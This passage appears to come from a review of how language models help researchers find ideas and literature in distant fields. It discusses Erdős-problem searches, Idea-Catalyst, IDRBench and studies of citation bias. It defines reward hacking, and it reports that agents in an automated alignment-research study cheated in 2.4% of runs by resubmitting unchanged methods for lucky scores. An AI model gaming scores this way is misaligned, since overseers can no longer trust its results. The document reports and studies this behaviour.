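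A larger count comes from a public wiki that the mathematician Terence Tao started. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that by the end of June, volunteers had recorded 81 problems that AI systems solved with little human help and without building on literature known beforehand. For 24 of them, or about 30%, someone later found comparable published work. The true share may be higher, since some earlier solutions may not have been found. Feng and colleagues say such duplication is very unusual for human mathematicians, and suggest that many of these solutions are so simple that nobody would have noticed them if a person had found them.

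The searches also miss papers. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a GPT-5.2 solution to problem 333 on Christmas morning as a first for AI. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. Aletheia had already found that paper, but Sawhney and Sellke's October search apparently had not, even though they had asked about every open problem. By then Bloom and Tao were posting failed AI searches on the site as informal evidence that a problem was open, and this case shows that such evidence can be weak. The compilers of *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open problems, also used AI agents to check each problem's status, but a later review removed a problem because the answer was already in the literature.

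None of this shows how often GPT-5 misses papers, because nobody knows how many of the open problems have forgotten solutions. *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems* (Alexander, Leonen and colleagues, 2026) avoided this difficulty by using theorems already known to exist. Three mathematicians described 111 results from memory, and each tool had to find them.

| Tool | What it had to find | Found in the top 20 |
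|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.2 with web search | The theorem | 19.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | The theorem | 27.0% |
| Alexander and colleagues' engine | The theorem | 45.0% |
| Google search | The paper | 37.8% |
| Alexander and colleagues' engine | The paper | 56.8% |

The study is independent of OpenAI and Google, but its researchers built the engine that won. They counted an answer as a miss if it gave the right theorem but the wrong theorem number, so ChatGPT may have led users to the right paper more often than its score implies. Even so, the general assistants missed most of the theorems, and that failure rate is hard to see from a list of successes like the one in the November paper.

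Almost all of that engine's theorems come from the preprint server arXiv, which began in 1991, so it probably wouldn't find Pommerenke's remark. In *Matlas*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a similar engine from 435,000 journal papers published between 1826 and 2025. Their engine attaches to each theorem the definitions that the theorem depends on, which would have helped with "subharmonic" in problem 515. They haven't reported how accurate it is.

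Models have since solved Erdős problems that really were open, including the unit distance problem in May 2026, but proving something new is different from connecting two literatures.

### Why alignment questions are harder to check

Sawhney and Sellke could tell whether an old paper settled a problem because both the problem and the theorem had exact statements. For problem 1043, the decision depends only on whether 2.386 is greater than 2.

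Mathematics loses this advantage when the question is loosely worded. Feng and colleagues found that 50 of Aletheia's 63 technically correct answers solved versions of the problems that Erdős had not intended, often trivial ones. This usually happened because a term had more than one valid meaning. A computer check of the proofs would not have caught these mistakes, because the proofs were correct.

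Most alignment questions are at least this loose. In the earlier example of a model that drifts, a control engineer can confirm that an assistant has stated Lyapunov's theorem correctly. But two experts could accept the proof and still disagree about whether the theorem is relevant, because they define the model's intended behaviour differently.

This makes GPT-5's tendency to overrate partial progress more of a problem. Sawhney and Sellke could correct for it because they could see exactly what a partial result left unproved. A result from an outside field is rarely more than partial progress on an alignment question, and researchers may disagree about what is left. Such disagreement would also make a test like Alexander and colleagues' difficult to build, because each query needs an answer that experts agree is right.

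A missing source also does more damage in alignment research than in mathematics. A mathematician can check a proof without a reference, but an alignment researcher who receives an unsourced argument from economics can't easily find out what economists assumed when they made it, or whether they later abandoned the argument.

Some alignment questions can be stated exactly. For example, researchers in agent foundations may want to know whether someone has already proved a particular lemma, and the Erdős searches are a fair guide to what a model can do there.

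## Idea-Catalyst and other systems that search distant disciplines for ideas

In the mathematical cases, someone gave GPT-5 an exact statement and asked for related work. An alignment researcher often starts with a loosely worded goal and doesn't know which field to ask about. Some recent systems try to choose the field for her. In DiscipLink (2024), a researcher and a language model explore other disciplines together. The researcher names the fields, or the model suggests them using its existing knowledge. Kargupta, Mehri and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sparking Scientific Creativity via LLM-Driven Interdisciplinary Inspiration* that this approach favours nearby or familiar fields, and they designed Idea-Catalyst to search more distant ones.

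### How Idea-Catalyst gets from a goal to a distant field

The user describes a problem in one or two sentences and names its field. A language model then carries out six steps.

1. It splits the problem into research questions. For "effective and reliable human-AI collaboration", one question was how a system should decide when to take the initiative and when to defer to the person.
2. It retrieves papers on each question from the problem's own field, and judges whether the field has largely answered the question, partly answered it or barely explored it. It also lists the challenges that remain.
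3. It restates each open question or challenge without the field's jargon. The example became "When should control be exercised versus withheld?"
4. It picks outside disciplines that may have studied the restated question, leaving out close neighbours of the user's field, and searches each one in that discipline's own vocabulary. If most of the papers it finds are irrelevant, it drops the discipline.
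5. It extracts concepts from the remaining papers and translates them back into an "idea fragment", a deliberately incomplete proposal that links a challenge, a borrowed concept and a reason why the concept might help.
6. It compares the fragments in pairs and ranks them by their promise as links between fields.

The jargon-free restatement should keep a phrase such as "robustness to distribution shift" from confining the search to machine learning.

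### How the evaluation worked

Kargupta and colleagues tested Idea-Catalyst on 400 problems from papers that had drawn inspiration from another field. The system ran on Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, and could search only papers from before the year each problem's original paper appeared. Another language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, then compared each result with the idea in the original paper and chose the better one, so the scores are win rates against published research.

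The first baseline, free-form retrieval, is based on DiscipLink but has no human partner. It lets the model choose which fields are relevant, search them and write ideas. The second, guided retrieval, reads papers from the problem's own field and then has to search distant ones, but it doesn't identify unsolved challenges or restate them without jargon.

| Win rate of the top-ranked result | Free-form retrieval | Guided retrieval | Idea-Catalyst |
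|---|---|---|---|
| Insightfulness of the borrowed concepts | 18.3% | 73.0% | 85.5% |
| Relevance of the borrowed concepts | 47.8% | 62.3% | 60.3% |
| Novelty of the idea | 13.5% | 68.0% | 83.3% |
| Usefulness of the idea | 35.5% | 70.3% | 65.8% |
| Idea overall | 30.5% | 72.3% | 71.3% |

Idea-Catalyst's headline gains over guided retrieval, 21% in novelty and 16% in insightfulness, are averages over the top one, two and three results. They correspond to win-rate differences of about 15 and 12 percentage points. Its top-ranked idea was more novel but 4.5 points less useful, and its top-ranked concepts were 2 points less relevant. Across the top three results, Idea-Catalyst is slightly ahead on both usefulness and relevance.

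The judge's instructions favoured Idea-Catalyst because they counted the distance between the two fields toward novelty and excluded practicality from usefulness. A system that seeks out distant fields will do well on such a test whether or not its ideas work. The small model's reported win rates against published researchers, 83% on novelty and 66% on usefulness, are also hard to believe. The published ideas were at a disadvantage because Qwen3-14B had condensed each one from the paper's abstract and left out the results. The comparison between systems is more informative than the comparison with people, but it still depends on this one judge's judgment.

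Kargupta and colleagues tested the system with some parts removed or replaced. Without steps 1 and 2, the top idea's novelty fell by about one point and its usefulness by almost five. Replacing the ranking in step 6 with a simple count of relevant papers left novelty unchanged. They did not report a version without the jargon-free restatement, the most interesting part of the system, so its contribution is unknown.

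Six PhD researchers also tried the system on problems from their own work. On a scale of 1 to 5, they gave the research questions 4.0 for relevance, the borrowed concepts 3.2 for insightfulness, and the final ideas 3.2 for novelty and 3.0 for usefulness. Several wanted to read more about concepts the system had shown them, which is exposure in the sense used here. They also found the output wordy and gave their lowest score, 2.8, to how easy the reasoning was to follow. The study reports no ratings of the baselines, so the researchers' scores can't confirm the gains of 21% and 16%.

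Kargupta and colleagues counted the source fields of the top three ideas for each problem, at most 1,200 ideas in all. The most useful result for the debate about ordinary use is that the free-form retrieval baseline took 947 of them from computer science, even though its task was to look for ideas in other fields. A model that may choose any field apparently tends to stay close to the problem's own field unless an explicit rule makes it look further away.

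That rule doesn't guarantee variety. On a scale where 0 means every idea came from one field and 1 means an even spread across fields, free-form retrieval scored 0.33, guided retrieval 0.81 and Idea-Catalyst 0.68. For many AI problems, Idea-Catalyst drew on psychology more than on any other field, so alignment researchers who all used it could converge on psychology.

### An alignment question restated for economists

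The following example is an illustration that goes through the same steps by hand. Idea-Catalyst did not produce it.

Suppose an alignment researcher asks how an overseer can notice reward hacking, where an AI model scores well on a measure without doing the intended task, for instance by making a program's tests pass without making the program work. Without the jargon, the question becomes what happens when someone pays an agent on a measure that covers only part of the job. Economists have studied this as a problem of incentives for several tasks, and a search in those terms would lead to Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 economic model. It belongs to the same tradition as the work on incomplete contracts.

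In a simple version, a worker divides her effort between a task that her employer can measure and one that he can't. She does some of the unmeasured work even without a bonus, because she doesn't mind a certain amount of work. The employer pays her a bonus of $\alpha$ for each unit of measured output. The best bonus is

$$\alpha^* = \frac{B_1 - s B_2}{1 + r\sigma^2 k}.$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are what one more unit of measured and unmeasured work is worth to the employer, and $s$ is how much unmeasured work she drops for each extra unit of measured work. The numerator is therefore the net value of each extra unit of measured work. The denominator reflects risk. If the measure is noisy (a high $\sigma^2$) and she dislikes uncertain pay (a high $r$), the employer has to compensate her for the risk, so a smaller bonus is better. $k$ is how much the bonus has to rise to get one more unit of measured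 work.

Suppose the measure is perfect, so the denominator is 1, and let $B_1 = 1$ and $B_2 = 2$. If she drops a quarter of a unit of unmeasured work for each extra unit of measured work, the best bonus is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. If she drops half a unit, the best bonus is zero, so a flat salary is best even though the measured task is valuable and the employer can measure it perfectly.

The researcher wanted to know how to notice gaming, but this elegant result shows how large a bonus an employer should pay if he already knows what the measure leaves out and what that is worth. She can still get a hint from it. If raising the bonus makes the unmeasured work worse, an overseer could increase the weight of the measure during training and watch whether some unrewarded quality declines.

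Several of the model's assumptions also fail for a trained network.

- The worker drops unmeasured work because her time and energy are limited. Training a network on one behaviour may spoil another or improve it, so $s$ could even be negative, and someone would have to measure it.
- The size of the bonus matters because she weighs it against the cost of her own effort. A network has no such cost. If the measure is the only reward, halving it leaves the ranking of behaviours the same, as in the self-driving-car example, and a reward of zero teaches nothing. Developers can restore part of this assumption with a penalty for moving away from the network's original behaviour.
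- The dislike of risk, $r$, has no obvious counterpart in a network.
- Her measured output rises only when she works on the measured task. A network that rewrites the tests raises its score without doing any of the work. The economists' formula therefore describes neglect, while much of reward hacking is closer to cheating.

Restating a problem in general terms makes it possible to search distant fields, but it also makes superficial analogies easy, because words like "agent", "pay" and "measure" leave out the differences between fields. For example, someone might carelessly conclude that developers should weaken a model's reward because economists recommend weaker incentives when a measure is partial. Each term has a counterpart in both fields, but the advice may have no effect. Idea-Catalyst prompts its model to explain how a combination would make up for the limits of each field, but it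 has no separate step for checking the assumptions of the borrowed theory.

### Whether models can reject bad combinations

Because people have to check whatever a system proposes, it helps if the system can recognize a bad combination. Shen, de Sousa and colleagues (2026), in *IDRBench*, tested this with 335 recent interdisciplinary papers. For each one, annotators identified the earlier papers from different disciplines whose ideas it combined, usually two. The benchmark has three tasks:

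- Identification: decide from a title and abstract whether a paper is interdisciplinary, and name its disciplines.
- Integration: given two earlier papers, decide whether joining them would make a new, feasible and interdisciplinary idea, and if so, write it.
- Recommendation: given one earlier paper, rank a list of about 30 others so that its real partner comes near the top.

The integration task has ten bad pairs for every good one. The bad pairs are random papers, drawn from different disciplines in one version and from the same sub-discipline in the other. The scores for identification and integration give equal weight to the "yes" and "no" cases, and 1 is perfect. A program that answered "no" to every pair would score about 0.48 on integration. In the recommendation task, a model scores 1 for ranking the partner first, ½ for ranking it second, and so on. Shen and colleagues say they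 tested ten models, although their results cover twelve. The table gives the scores for prompts without worked examples.

| Task | Lowest score | Highest score | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 0.47 (Llama 3.3) | 0.63 (o4-mini) | 0.18 (their figure for random guessing) |
| Integration, bad pairs from different disciplines | 0.25 (GPT-5 nano) | 0.81 (Llama 3.3) | 0.48 (always "no") |
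| Integration, bad pairs from one sub-discipline | 0.15 (GPT-5 nano) | 0.59 (GPT-4o mini) | 0.48 (always "no") |
| Recommendation | 0.45 (Claude Sonnet 4) | 0.66 (Qwen 2.5) | 0.13 (random order) |

Most models could tell a real pair from two random papers in different disciplines. But when both papers in the bad pairs came from the same sub-discipline, seven of the twelve models did worse than they would have by always answering "no". These errors were partly failures to apply the definition of interdisciplinary work, since two papers on the same topic may well combine into a good idea. Still, approving too readily is a serious fault in a filter. After seeing three worked examples, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted almost every real pair, but also more than half of the random pairs from different disciplines.

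The five models that reason at length before answering did worse on integration than the others. Shen and colleagues suggest that reasoning can hinder creative tasks. However, three of the five are small, cheap models, and a limit of 1,500 tokens per answer may have cut their reasoning short. All twelve models are also well behind those researchers use now. The recommendation scores look good, but the wrong candidates were random papers from other disciplines, which makes the task far easier than finding useful papers among the 191,000 in the ScholarCatalyst test.

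Ratings of the resulting ideas depended on who judged them and what they judged. Six annotators rated 60 ideas by Gemini 2.0 Flash at about 4 out of 5 for clarity and for whether they really joined the two papers. Shen and colleagues then generated proposals from the published papers of 56 researchers and asked those researchers to rate them. The researchers often understood a proposal but did not want to pursue it. Of their 80 ratings, 40 were high (4 or 5) for clarity, but only 30 were high for interest and 37 were low (1 or 2) for interest.

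### How a model can combine constantly and still be narrow

In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) compared the ideas that people and models developed from the same reading. They took 11,683 papers from three machine-learning conferences and the journal Nature Communications, and identified four to eight earlier works that had probably led to each one. Nine models received the titles and abstracts of those works and proposed a new idea. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then sorted the human and model ideas by the gap that motivated them and by type of method, using seven categories for each.

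A disconnect between literatures, methods or bodies of evidence motivated only 12.1% of the human ideas, but 47.1% to 64.2% of the models' ideas, depending on the model. Methods that mainly synthesized or unified existing approaches made up 5.1% of the human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the models'. The human motivations were also spread more evenly across categories. They scored 0.93 on an evenness scale like the one for source fields, while the models' scored between 0.55 and 0.76. A set of ideas with 60% in one category and the rest spread evenly over the other six would score 0.71.

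Constant combining can produce a narrow range of ideas despite the enormous number of possible combinations, because the ingredients can vary while the operation stays the same. A model might propose to integrate interpretability with reward modelling, then control theory with red-teaming, then economics with debate between AI systems. Each pair would qualify as unusual under a count of journal pairs like Uzzi's. Yet each proposal rests on the assumption that the problem is a missing connection. None of them involves checking whether the reward model measures the right thing, proving that a method can't work, or replacing one faulty component.

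Chen, Zhao and Cohan found this pattern when they summarized each idea from people and two of the models in one sentence. "Integrate" was the main verb in 34.2% of the summaries of the models' ideas and 2.35% of the human ones, while "replace" was the main verb in 0.92% and 9.13%, respectively. Given the same reading, the two models also produced ideas that were more similar to each other than to the human idea. This is close to what critics of homogenization fear, since switching to another company's model may not bring much variety.

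Reasoning before answering moved both models further from the human pattern. The share of ideas about bridging a gap rose from 49.7% to 71.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 52.2% to 59.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Replacing the abstracts with summaries of the full papers also moved both models further from the human pattern.

The study's prompt invited bridging by asking the models to look for gaps across the papers, although Chen, Zhao and Cohan report that other prompts gave similar results. The human ideas had also survived months of work and peer review, whereas the models' ideas were first drafts. People may begin with just as many "combine these" ideas and later drop them. The papers were closely related, too, so most of the bridging ideas linked similar work. The study shows that models tend to combine the papers they are given, but it doesn't show that they are good at connecting distant fields.

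Chen, Zhao and Cohan also had GPT-5.4-mini flag superficial combinations of earlier work. It flagged 20.6% of the ideas from Qwen3-8B and 13.7% from Qwen3-32B, but under 0.5% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Idea-Catalyst's main tests used a Qwen3 model between the 8B and 32B versions in size, so a stronger model might give it better fragments. GPT-5.4-mini also scored Claude's ideas as slightly more specific than the human ones, but Claude's were still narrow as a group, clustering around bridging and synthesis.

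One way to make models' ideas more diverse is to start the models on different topics. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write over 90,000 proposals from literature up to 2025, then compared them with papers that people published in 2026. In the area of machine learning systems, one of four in the study, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 17% for the diversity of its ideas when it could choose freely. It scored 53% when each copy had its own topic and could read the others' proposals. The human papers scored 85%.

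The proposals still rarely resembled what people went on to do, matching human ideas at 18% of the rate at which the human papers matched one another. They did better on problems and motivations than on concrete approaches and research plans. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) reports a similar split. Automated researchers fully recovered 24% of the checklist items about a paper's problem, but 5% of those about its research gap, motivation or method.

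A tool meant to find what people overlook may propose good ideas that don't match published work, so Zhong and colleagues asked experts to review proposals without knowing who or what had written them. The proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper fared worst, which suggests that most were weak ideas rather than missed opportunities. But the experts were judging only plans, and they may undervalue approaches foreign to their field.

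### When people carried out the ideas

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, researchers in natural language processing reviewed ideas without knowing their source and judged those from a language-model agent to be more novel than those from experts. These ratings were forecasts of how the ideas would turn out, and Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) later tested them in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* by having people do the research.

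They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers one idea from the earlier study. The agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had generated 24 of the ideas, and experts had written the other 19. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments, and each wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers scored the results from 1 to 10, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

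| | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The model ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' on all four measures. They also ended up lower on all four, but that final difference isn't statistically significant when each idea's scores are averaged across reviewers. The study therefore shows that the model ideas' early advantage disappeared, but not that they were worse in the end. The scores before the experiments also predicted the later ones poorly. Among the model ideas, those that reviewers had found most exciting tended to excite them less afterwards.

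The researchers simplified some experiments, leaving out a planned evaluation by human raters in six projects, but this explains only a small part of the drop, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retraces the study's reasoning. The model's age is a better reason for caution, since it dates from 2024. The ideas were also limited to language processing. An idea from a distant field has to apply to the new field as well as hold up in the experiment, so its early ratings may be even less reliable.

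One alignment study tested ideas by experiment instead of having raters judge them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten failures, such as deception and reward hacking, in small models. Each agent surveyed the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour and used the score to plan its next attempt. For comparison, 28 researchers with AI safety experience contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

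Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. But narrow ideas can sometimes be enough, because when a test takes half an hour, an agent can make up for mediocre ideas by trying many of them. The agents' range of methods stayed flat or shrank slightly as their scores rose, and they did no better on the failures where they explored more widely.

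This depends on having a measure that is hard to game, which brings back the multitask problem. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found that agents that optimized a single benchmark did not find methods that generalized. In the main experiments, they therefore scored each method on three to five benchmarks and gave it a zero if it failed to improve on even one. They also kept another benchmark hidden from the agents, which corresponds to the unrewarded quality in the economics example. Even so, they caught cheating in 2.4% of the runs, including agents that resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

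The agents worked on failures for which public benchmarks already existed, and nobody required them to borrow from distant fields. Developers could test Idea-Catalyst on such failures in the same way, by turning its fragments and those of guided retrieval into training methods, giving both the same computing budget, and comparing the results on a hidden benchmark. This test would not work for a question in agent foundations about what a goal is, because no benchmark exists for it.

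## What researchers read and cite after adopting language models

Tests like IDRBench measure what a model does on assigned tasks, but not what happens when researchers use one in their daily work. Kusumegi and colleagues compared records of what people read and cited before and after they began using language models. They report that both reading and references became more varied.

### Visitors from Bing and visitors from Google

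In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a version of its search engine that ran on GPT-4. Kusumegi and colleagues call it the first widely adopted AI search tool. To see whether it changed what people read, they used logs of 246 million views and downloads on arXiv, which record the user, the document and the referring site. They used people who arrived from Google as the comparison group.

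The method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much one group changed with how much another group changed over the same period. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Books opened per 1,000 visits | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors from Google | 20 | 24 | 1.2 |
| Visitors from Bing | 10 | 15 | 1.5 |

The rate rose by 50% among Bing's visitors and by 20% among Google's, who didn't have Bing Chat, so some of the rise at Bing would probably have happened anyway. Dividing 1.5 by 1.2 gives 1.25, an effect of 25%. (The name "difference-in-differences" comes from the version that subtracts, where $(15 - 10) - (24 - 20)$ gives one extra book per 1,000 visits.) The two groups can start at different levels, because the method assumes only that both rates would have changed by the same factor without Bing Chat.

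After the release, visitors from Bing opened books at a 26.3% higher rate relative to visitors from Google. The median document they opened was about two months (0.18 years) newer, and they opened documents with fewer existing citations. Kusumegi and colleagues presume that visitors opened more books because language models can find material deep inside long texts.

This design is fairly good because Microsoft chose the release date for reasons unrelated to researchers' reading habits. It could still mislead if Microsoft changed Bing's ordinary rankings at about the same time. Many visitors from Bing never used the chat, and some visitors from Google were presumably using ChatGPT, which would make the measured effect smaller than the true effect on people who used the chat.

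### What adopters cite

People open many papers that they never cite, so Kusumegi and colleagues also linked 2.1 million preprints to 101.6 million citations of earlier work. The preprints date from January 2018 to June 2024 and come from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities). The comparison works the same way, except that each author's starting date is when one of their papers first shows signs of language model use. Authors whose papers show no such signs are the comparison group.

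| Change after adoption | All | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations to books | +11.9% | +14.1% | +7.8% | +2.5% (not significant) |
| Median age of references | −0.379 years | −0.436 | −0.222 | −0.422 |
| Citation counts of the works cited | −2.34% | −4.29% | −0.80% | −0.92% (not significant) |

These changes are small. An author who used to cite two books per paper would cite one more every four papers or so. The drop in citation counts is roughly the difference between a reference with 100 citations and one with 98. This drop may partly reflect the result about age, since newer papers have had less time to collect citations. In SSRN, which includes much of economics and law, only the result about age is significant.

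Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that models direct scholars to "a broader body of knowledge". Their figures better support the weaker claim that adopters did not shift toward famous papers as some had feared.

### Inferring adoption from an abstract

Nobody recorded which authors used a language model, so Kusumegi and colleagues inferred it from wording. They measured how often each word appears in abstracts from before 2023, had GPT-3.5 rewrite those abstracts, and measured the word frequencies again. Suppose, hypothetically, that a word appears in 1 of every 1,000 original abstracts and 20 of every 1,000 rewritten ones. Finding that word in a new abstract then favours machine assistance by 20 to 1. They combined the evidence from many words and counted an author as an adopter from the first abstract that passed a threshold onward.

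This method can misclassify researchers when the question is what they read. It counts someone who asks ChatGPT for literature every day as a non-user if she writes her own abstracts, and it counts someone who uses ChatGPT only to polish his English as an adopter. It also can't identify which co-author used the model, and it misses people who edit the model's text heavily.

Prolific authors are also more likely to be labelled adopters by mistake. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of abstracts, an author with two papers has about a 10% chance of a false label, and an author with ten has about a 40% chance. Kusumegi and colleagues found that adopters later posted 36% more preprints on arXiv and 60% more on SSRN than similar non-adopters. They acknowledge that an author's apparent adoption date may depend on how much the author is writing.

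An author's references could also change because the author switches to a fast-moving topic, where they will cite younger papers, and may start using a language model at the same time. Kusumegi and colleagues tested many alternative settings but don't claim to have shown cause and effect. The Bing comparison is less open to this objection and shows the same three changes in reading, which makes a small but real shift more believable.

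### Books, age and citation counts are not distance

The most serious limit of these measures for the debate about bridges is that they don't track which field a work comes from. If an alignment researcher started citing a deep-learning textbook, a month-old preprint on interpretability and a workshop paper with three citations, her citations would shift in the direction of all three findings, even though all three works are from machine learning.

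Measures based on the age of references, their citation counts and the number of books among them can suggest that borrowing between fields has fallen when it has risen. If a researcher outside economics cites Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 model of incentives, she has borrowed from economics, but her references look older and more famous, and she has cited no more books than before. Outsiders often meet a field through its classics, so a real rise in borrowing between fields might make references older and more cited.

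Kusumegi and colleagues left to future research the question of whether researchers cross disciplinary boundaries. Their data end in June 2024, before the arrival of reasoning models and research agents that search on their own. The reading logs cover only arXiv, so they would miss a computer scientist who began to read economics journals. But arXiv labels its papers by subject, so someone with the same logs could count how often readers open papers outside their usual subjects.

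Fang and Evans (2025) studied distance with the same adoption data in *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*. They call a reference generalizing if the citing paper cites none of the works that the reference cites and none of the other works that cite it. For example, an alignment paper makes a generalizing reference if it cites one control-theory text and nothing linked to it by citation. Papers that receive a high share of these references are cited from other domains about twice as often as papers with a low share, so the measure is related to distance.

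After authors adopted language models, their share of generalizing references rose by 0.050 standard deviations on arXiv, 0.081 on SSRN and 0.117 on bioRxiv. If the shares followed a bell curve, the change would move a typical author from the 50th percentile to the 52nd on arXiv and to the 55th on bioRxiv. Fang and Evans say the result holds when they instead use the share of references from other domains, or the distance between a paper and its references.

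This is the most direct evidence that adopters cite more distant work, but it has the same problems as other evidence that infers adoption from abstracts, and Fang and Evans call it suggestive. A generalizing reference may also be a piece of software, or a loosely related paper that an assistant added to fill out a paragraph. Papers mention their generalizing references only 1.31 times on average, compared with 1.59 to 1.82 times for other references, which suggests that they more often use this work briefly than adapt it the way barrier functions had to be adapted.

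*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) reports that papers written with a model's help have more references, on a wider range of topics, than recent papers written without it. It warns that some of the extra references may be weakly related to the argument. A longer and more varied reference list therefore does not prove that the author understood the additional works.

### What a model recommends from memory

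Studies that ask models for references have found a strong bias toward famous papers, the opposite of what Kusumegi and colleagues found. In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the title, authors, year, journal and abstract of 10,000 papers from many fields, published between 1999 and 2021. For each paper, they asked for as many relevant references as the paper itself cited, 274,951 in total. The model had no search tool, so its answers came only from its training.

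About 43% of the model's suggested references matched a real publication in the database, though the strict matching probably missed some. Of those that matched, about 90% were among the most-cited 10% of works in their field and year, and over 60% were among the top 1%, more than twice the share among the papers' real references.

Algaba and colleagues found that the model's real suggestions had more citations than an equal number of the most-cited references from each paper's own list. They made this comparison to test a version of the objection that a model can recall only well-known papers correctly, so checking whether its suggestions exist removes the obscure ones.

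Only 8.8% of the suggested references that exist appeared in the paper's own reference list, but their titles matched the paper's subject about as closely as the titles of the references it actually cited. They also cited one another in much the same pattern, which suggests that they came from the same literature. And 28.7% of them came up for more than one paper, which is consistent with concerns about homogenization.

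### How both results can hold

A model that answers from memory tends to recall famous papers because its training text mentioned them often. Bing Chat searched the web, so its answers depended partly on which pages it found, and these could include a preprint from the previous week. Algaba and colleagues acknowledge that a test without search or follow-up questions doesn't reflect real use. The finding that both models and adopters favour books fits either explanation.

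The studies also measured different things. Algaba and colleagues examined what a model suggests, while Kusumegi and colleagues examined what people finally cite. Suppose a researcher asks for ten references and receives one obscure paper and nine famous ones that she already knows and would have cited anyway. Only the obscure paper changes her list, so the model's output makes her references slightly less famous even though it is heavily biased toward famous papers. A newcomer to the field would know none of the ten and might cite all of them. An alignment researcher who asks about control theory is in the newcomer's position, so the bias probably matters more for links between fields than for work within one's own field.

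Authors don't always check what a model suggests. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) studied invented references in published papers. Some invented references were attributed to real scientists, who had on average 69% more publications and 58% more citations than scientists named in comparable real references. The preference for famous names therefore also appears in at least some published reference lists.

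### Citation bias in newer models

Models newer than GPT-4o show a similar preference. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the citing sentences from 1,746 papers on language processing and asked six models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, to fill each gap with a sentence and real references. The papers appeared after the models' training ended, so the models could not have memorized them.

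The models' references generally had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the ones people used for the same purpose. The gap was much smaller in sentences that disagreed with earlier work, where two of the models chose less-cited papers than people did. But the papers they chose for those sentences were 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the ones people chose.

Liu and colleagues also counted the co-authorship links between each paper's authors and the authors it cited. The average was 3.40 links for people's references and 3.65 to 3.89 for the models'. People cited themselves or a direct collaborator in 7–10% of cases, compared with 0.5–1.6% for the models. The researchers suggest that models may therefore introduce authors to papers they would never have seen. This is a benefit, but someone with no close co-authorship link may still work in the same field. Liu and colleagues could trace a connection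 for only about a quarter of the references, and all of the citing papers were about language processing.

The models also removed some disagreement. When the original sentence criticized or contrasted with the cited work, a model's replacement endorsed the work it cited in 12.5–31.1% of cases. Giving GPT-5.1 live web search barely changed this. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) tested five AI tools against a benchmark of 102 articles and likewise found that they overstated agreement in the literature.

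That is worse than a bias toward famous papers for a researcher borrowing from an unfamiliar field. Famous papers can be a sensible place to start, but she also has to know which assumptions specialists dispute, because those may fail in her own problem.

Prestige can influence a model's recommendations even when it is given the papers to compare. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) gave eight models ten papers at a time and asked which best answered a question. They then swapped the publication venues, citation counts and author details between high- and low-prestige papers, leaving the titles and abstracts unchanged. The recommendation changed in 39.2% of cases overall, and in 22–27% for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. For questions about alignment, one of the 25 computer science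 topics, it changed in 27.3% of cases.

Some of these changes may be due to chance, because the models ran on default settings, which can produce different answers to the same question. When Jinadu and colleagues instead inflated the credentials of middle-ranking papers, the models chose those papers 27.1% of the time, hardly more than the 25.6% expected by chance. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose them slightly less often than chance. The better models therefore seem to be affected by prestige without consistently favoring it.

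Asking a model to ignore prestige does not reliably reduce the bias. A mild instruction raised the rate at which the three stronger models changed their recommendations by 3.9 percentage points. A stricter instruction to judge only the abstract lowered that rate across all eight models from 44.2% to 31.4%. The share of explanations that mentioned prestige fell much further, from 31.6% to 7.6%, so a user can't judge the bias from the reasons a model gives.

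### What search tools and research agents return

AI tools that search the web draw on a wider range of sources than models working from memory. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found that AI search engines cite somewhat less popular websites than those in Google's ordinary results. About 89% of the sites in Google's results were among the million most visited, compared with 81–86% for the AI engines. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that 25 websites received 28–32% of all citations from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, but 16% of those from Microsoft's Copilot.

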